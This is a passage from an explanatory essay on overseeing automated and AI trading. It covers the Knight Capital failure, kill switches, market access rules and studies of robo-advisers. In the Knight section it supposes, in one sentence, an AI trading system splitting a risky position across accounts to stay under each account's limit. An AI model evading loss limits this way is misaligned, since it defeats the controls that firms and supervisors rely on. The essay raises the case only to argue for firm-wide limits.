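Developers could apply the idea to software by making its reward proportional to the firm's profit, with no bonus for reaching a target. But Carroll assumes that the agent pursues its pay and that the principal can observe the output. A system that has learned to hold long-term bonds whatever happens isn't pursuing the reward its developers chose. Two profitable years also don't reveal the expected losses of a system that risks losing $150 million. The guarantee covers only the average, so a firm that a single loss can bankrupt also needs a hard limit on its losses.

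Rajan suggests that the greatest danger may be many systems doing the same thing at once, as automated selling did in the 1987 crash. He asked three chatbots to rewrite the first verse of "Mary Had a Little Lamb" more elegantly and got three quite different verses. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives somewhat better evidence that AI systems can behave differently, from simulations with two kinds of AI. Q-learning programs coordinated closely but were prone to bank runs. Language models were less prone to runs but behaved in varied and unpredictable ways. A supervisor could therefore encourage firms to use different kinds of system even if it could not explain any of them.

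### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in conventional software. Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg had once done this too, counting the shares traded so that it would stop when the customer's order was complete. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what went wrong:

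1. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.
2. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. The new code reused a signal that had once activated Power Peg. Nobody checked the installation.
3. From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, a Knight system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff generally didn't read messages of this type, which Knight hadn't designed as alerts.
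4. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began running Power Peg. Without the counter, it kept sending orders after it had already filled the customers' orders.
5. Staff saw a large position building up in one account but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers then began running Power Peg as well.

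In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had to buy back about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold in others.

Engineers could read every line of this software, and afterwards they could explain exactly what it had done. That didn't help Knight while the market was open, because the firm was losing an average of $10 million a minute, and an explanation that takes a day to find does little to limit losses that fast.

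A limit could have stopped the trading without anyone having to explain what the system was doing. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit would probably have stopped the trading almost immediately. Knight relied instead on people watching a screen that didn't display the limits and that lagged when trading was heavy.

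The failed repair also shows how an override can do harm. Staff removed the new code, which would have helped only if that code had been the cause. They could have stopped the orders without knowing the cause by disconnecting the router, and the SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to do so.

Knight's case supports kill switches for individual firms. The router handled roughly 1% of trading in US shares, so other brokers could have taken over Knight's customer orders. Brunnermeier's doubts are mainly about shutting down AI trading across a whole market, which might leave nobody to take over the orders.

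An AI system could also be harder to limit than Power Peg, which didn't adapt. A system rewarded for profit might learn to spread a risky position across several accounts to keep each one below its limit. A limit on the whole firm's exposure would prevent this, but Knight had none that could stop orders automatically.

### What supervisors require

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) describes as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The SEC adopted the rule in 2010, and it still applied to brokers in 2025 and 2026. It requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders above pre-set credit or capital limits. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. The rule doesn't require a broker to explain why its software chose a particular trade.

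The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading take a similar approach. Firms must test their algorithms and have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all of their outstanding orders.

Lending rules put more weight on reasons than trading rules do. A US lender that rejects a loan application must give the applicant specific reasons or say how to request them, even if it used a complicated model. Limits suit trading because the firm wants to contain its own losses, but a wrongly rejected applicant needs to know what to dispute.

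Supervisors have also begun to write broader rules for AI models. In September 2025, Canada's banking supervisor published a guideline, effective May 2027, that covers AI along with other models and calls for stronger controls where the risk is greater. All of these rules fall far short of Brunnermeier's proposal that supervisors have better models than the firms they supervise.

### Investors who can't see the method

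Private investors have long put money into hedge funds that keep their methods secret. Many have done well, which suggests that people can sensibly rely on a method they don't know, although Bernard Madoff's clients also saw steady returns for years from a secret method that turned out to be fraud. Brunnermeier argues that people can justifiably trust experts if somebody understands each part of the work and institutions can detect and punish failures. A hedge fund's managers usually understand their own method, but perhaps nobody understands how a neural network reaches its decisions.

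Most evidence on how investors use automation comes from robo-advisers, which are usually much simpler than financial firms' trading systems. They ask about a client's goals and tolerance for risk, recommend a mix of investments, and adjust it as prices change. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) reports a ten-week experiment in which people invested £50 of experimental money. One group received advice from an algorithm, another had an algorithm that invested for them unless they overruled it, and a third had no help.

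Almost 80% of the people invited to each group took part, so the offer of an algorithm did not affect participation. By the last round, 38% of those without help held only cash, compared with 25% of those who received advice and 0.4% of those whose algorithm invested by default. Default investing was worth almost £7.50 more to participants than having no help. Participants in the default group visited the site more often than the other groups, frequently just to confirm the algorithm's choice.

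The default was probably so effective because people's money stayed invested if they did nothing. The algorithm's choices were the best available by design, but a default would be just as effective at keeping people in a bad portfolio. The result is therefore not evidence that people can tell good automated advice from bad.

Bianchi and Brière's *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* studied French employee savings plans in which a robo-adviser sent alerts that savers could ignore. Fully automatic adjustments would have earned only slightly more, so keeping control cost savers little. *Do robots make us better investors?*, the Toulouse School of Economics' summary of the research, reports that savers logged in more often after adopting the service. They paid more attention rather than less, perhaps because the alerts gave them something to do.

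*New research analyzes investor reaction to robo-advisors* (2021) reports that lenders on a peer-to-peer platform often reduced their returns by changing how much they used a robo-adviser in response to its recent results. The French savers used their control better. Their alerts showed how far they had moved from a long-term target, which is probably a better reason to act than a few good or bad weeks of results.

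Explaining advice may not change whether people follow it. Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, ran a randomised trial covering 4,645 contracts at a French robo-adviser. Some clients saw a chart of the factors behind their recommended level of risk, and others saw only the recommendation. The chart didn't make clients more likely to accept the recommendation. However, the chart showed what was typical of people with the same risk score, so clients couldn't use it to find mistakes in their own assessments. As with doctors, a higher acceptance rate alone wouldn't have shown that the explanation was useful.

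Human advisers seem to have more influence. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm Aversion: Theory and Evidence from Robo-Advice*, studied clients of the investment company Vanguard who had an algorithm manage their portfolios. Vanguard assigned each client a human adviser based on the advisers' workloads, so the assignment was close to random. Clients whose advisers had a good record of keeping customers were about 23% less likely to quit in calm markets, and the difference was larger in turbulent ones. The advisers couldn't change the algorithm's returns, so they must have changed how clients felt about it or what they expected from it. Such reassurance would help clients who were about to abandon a good portfolio in a panic, but it could also keep others in a bad one.
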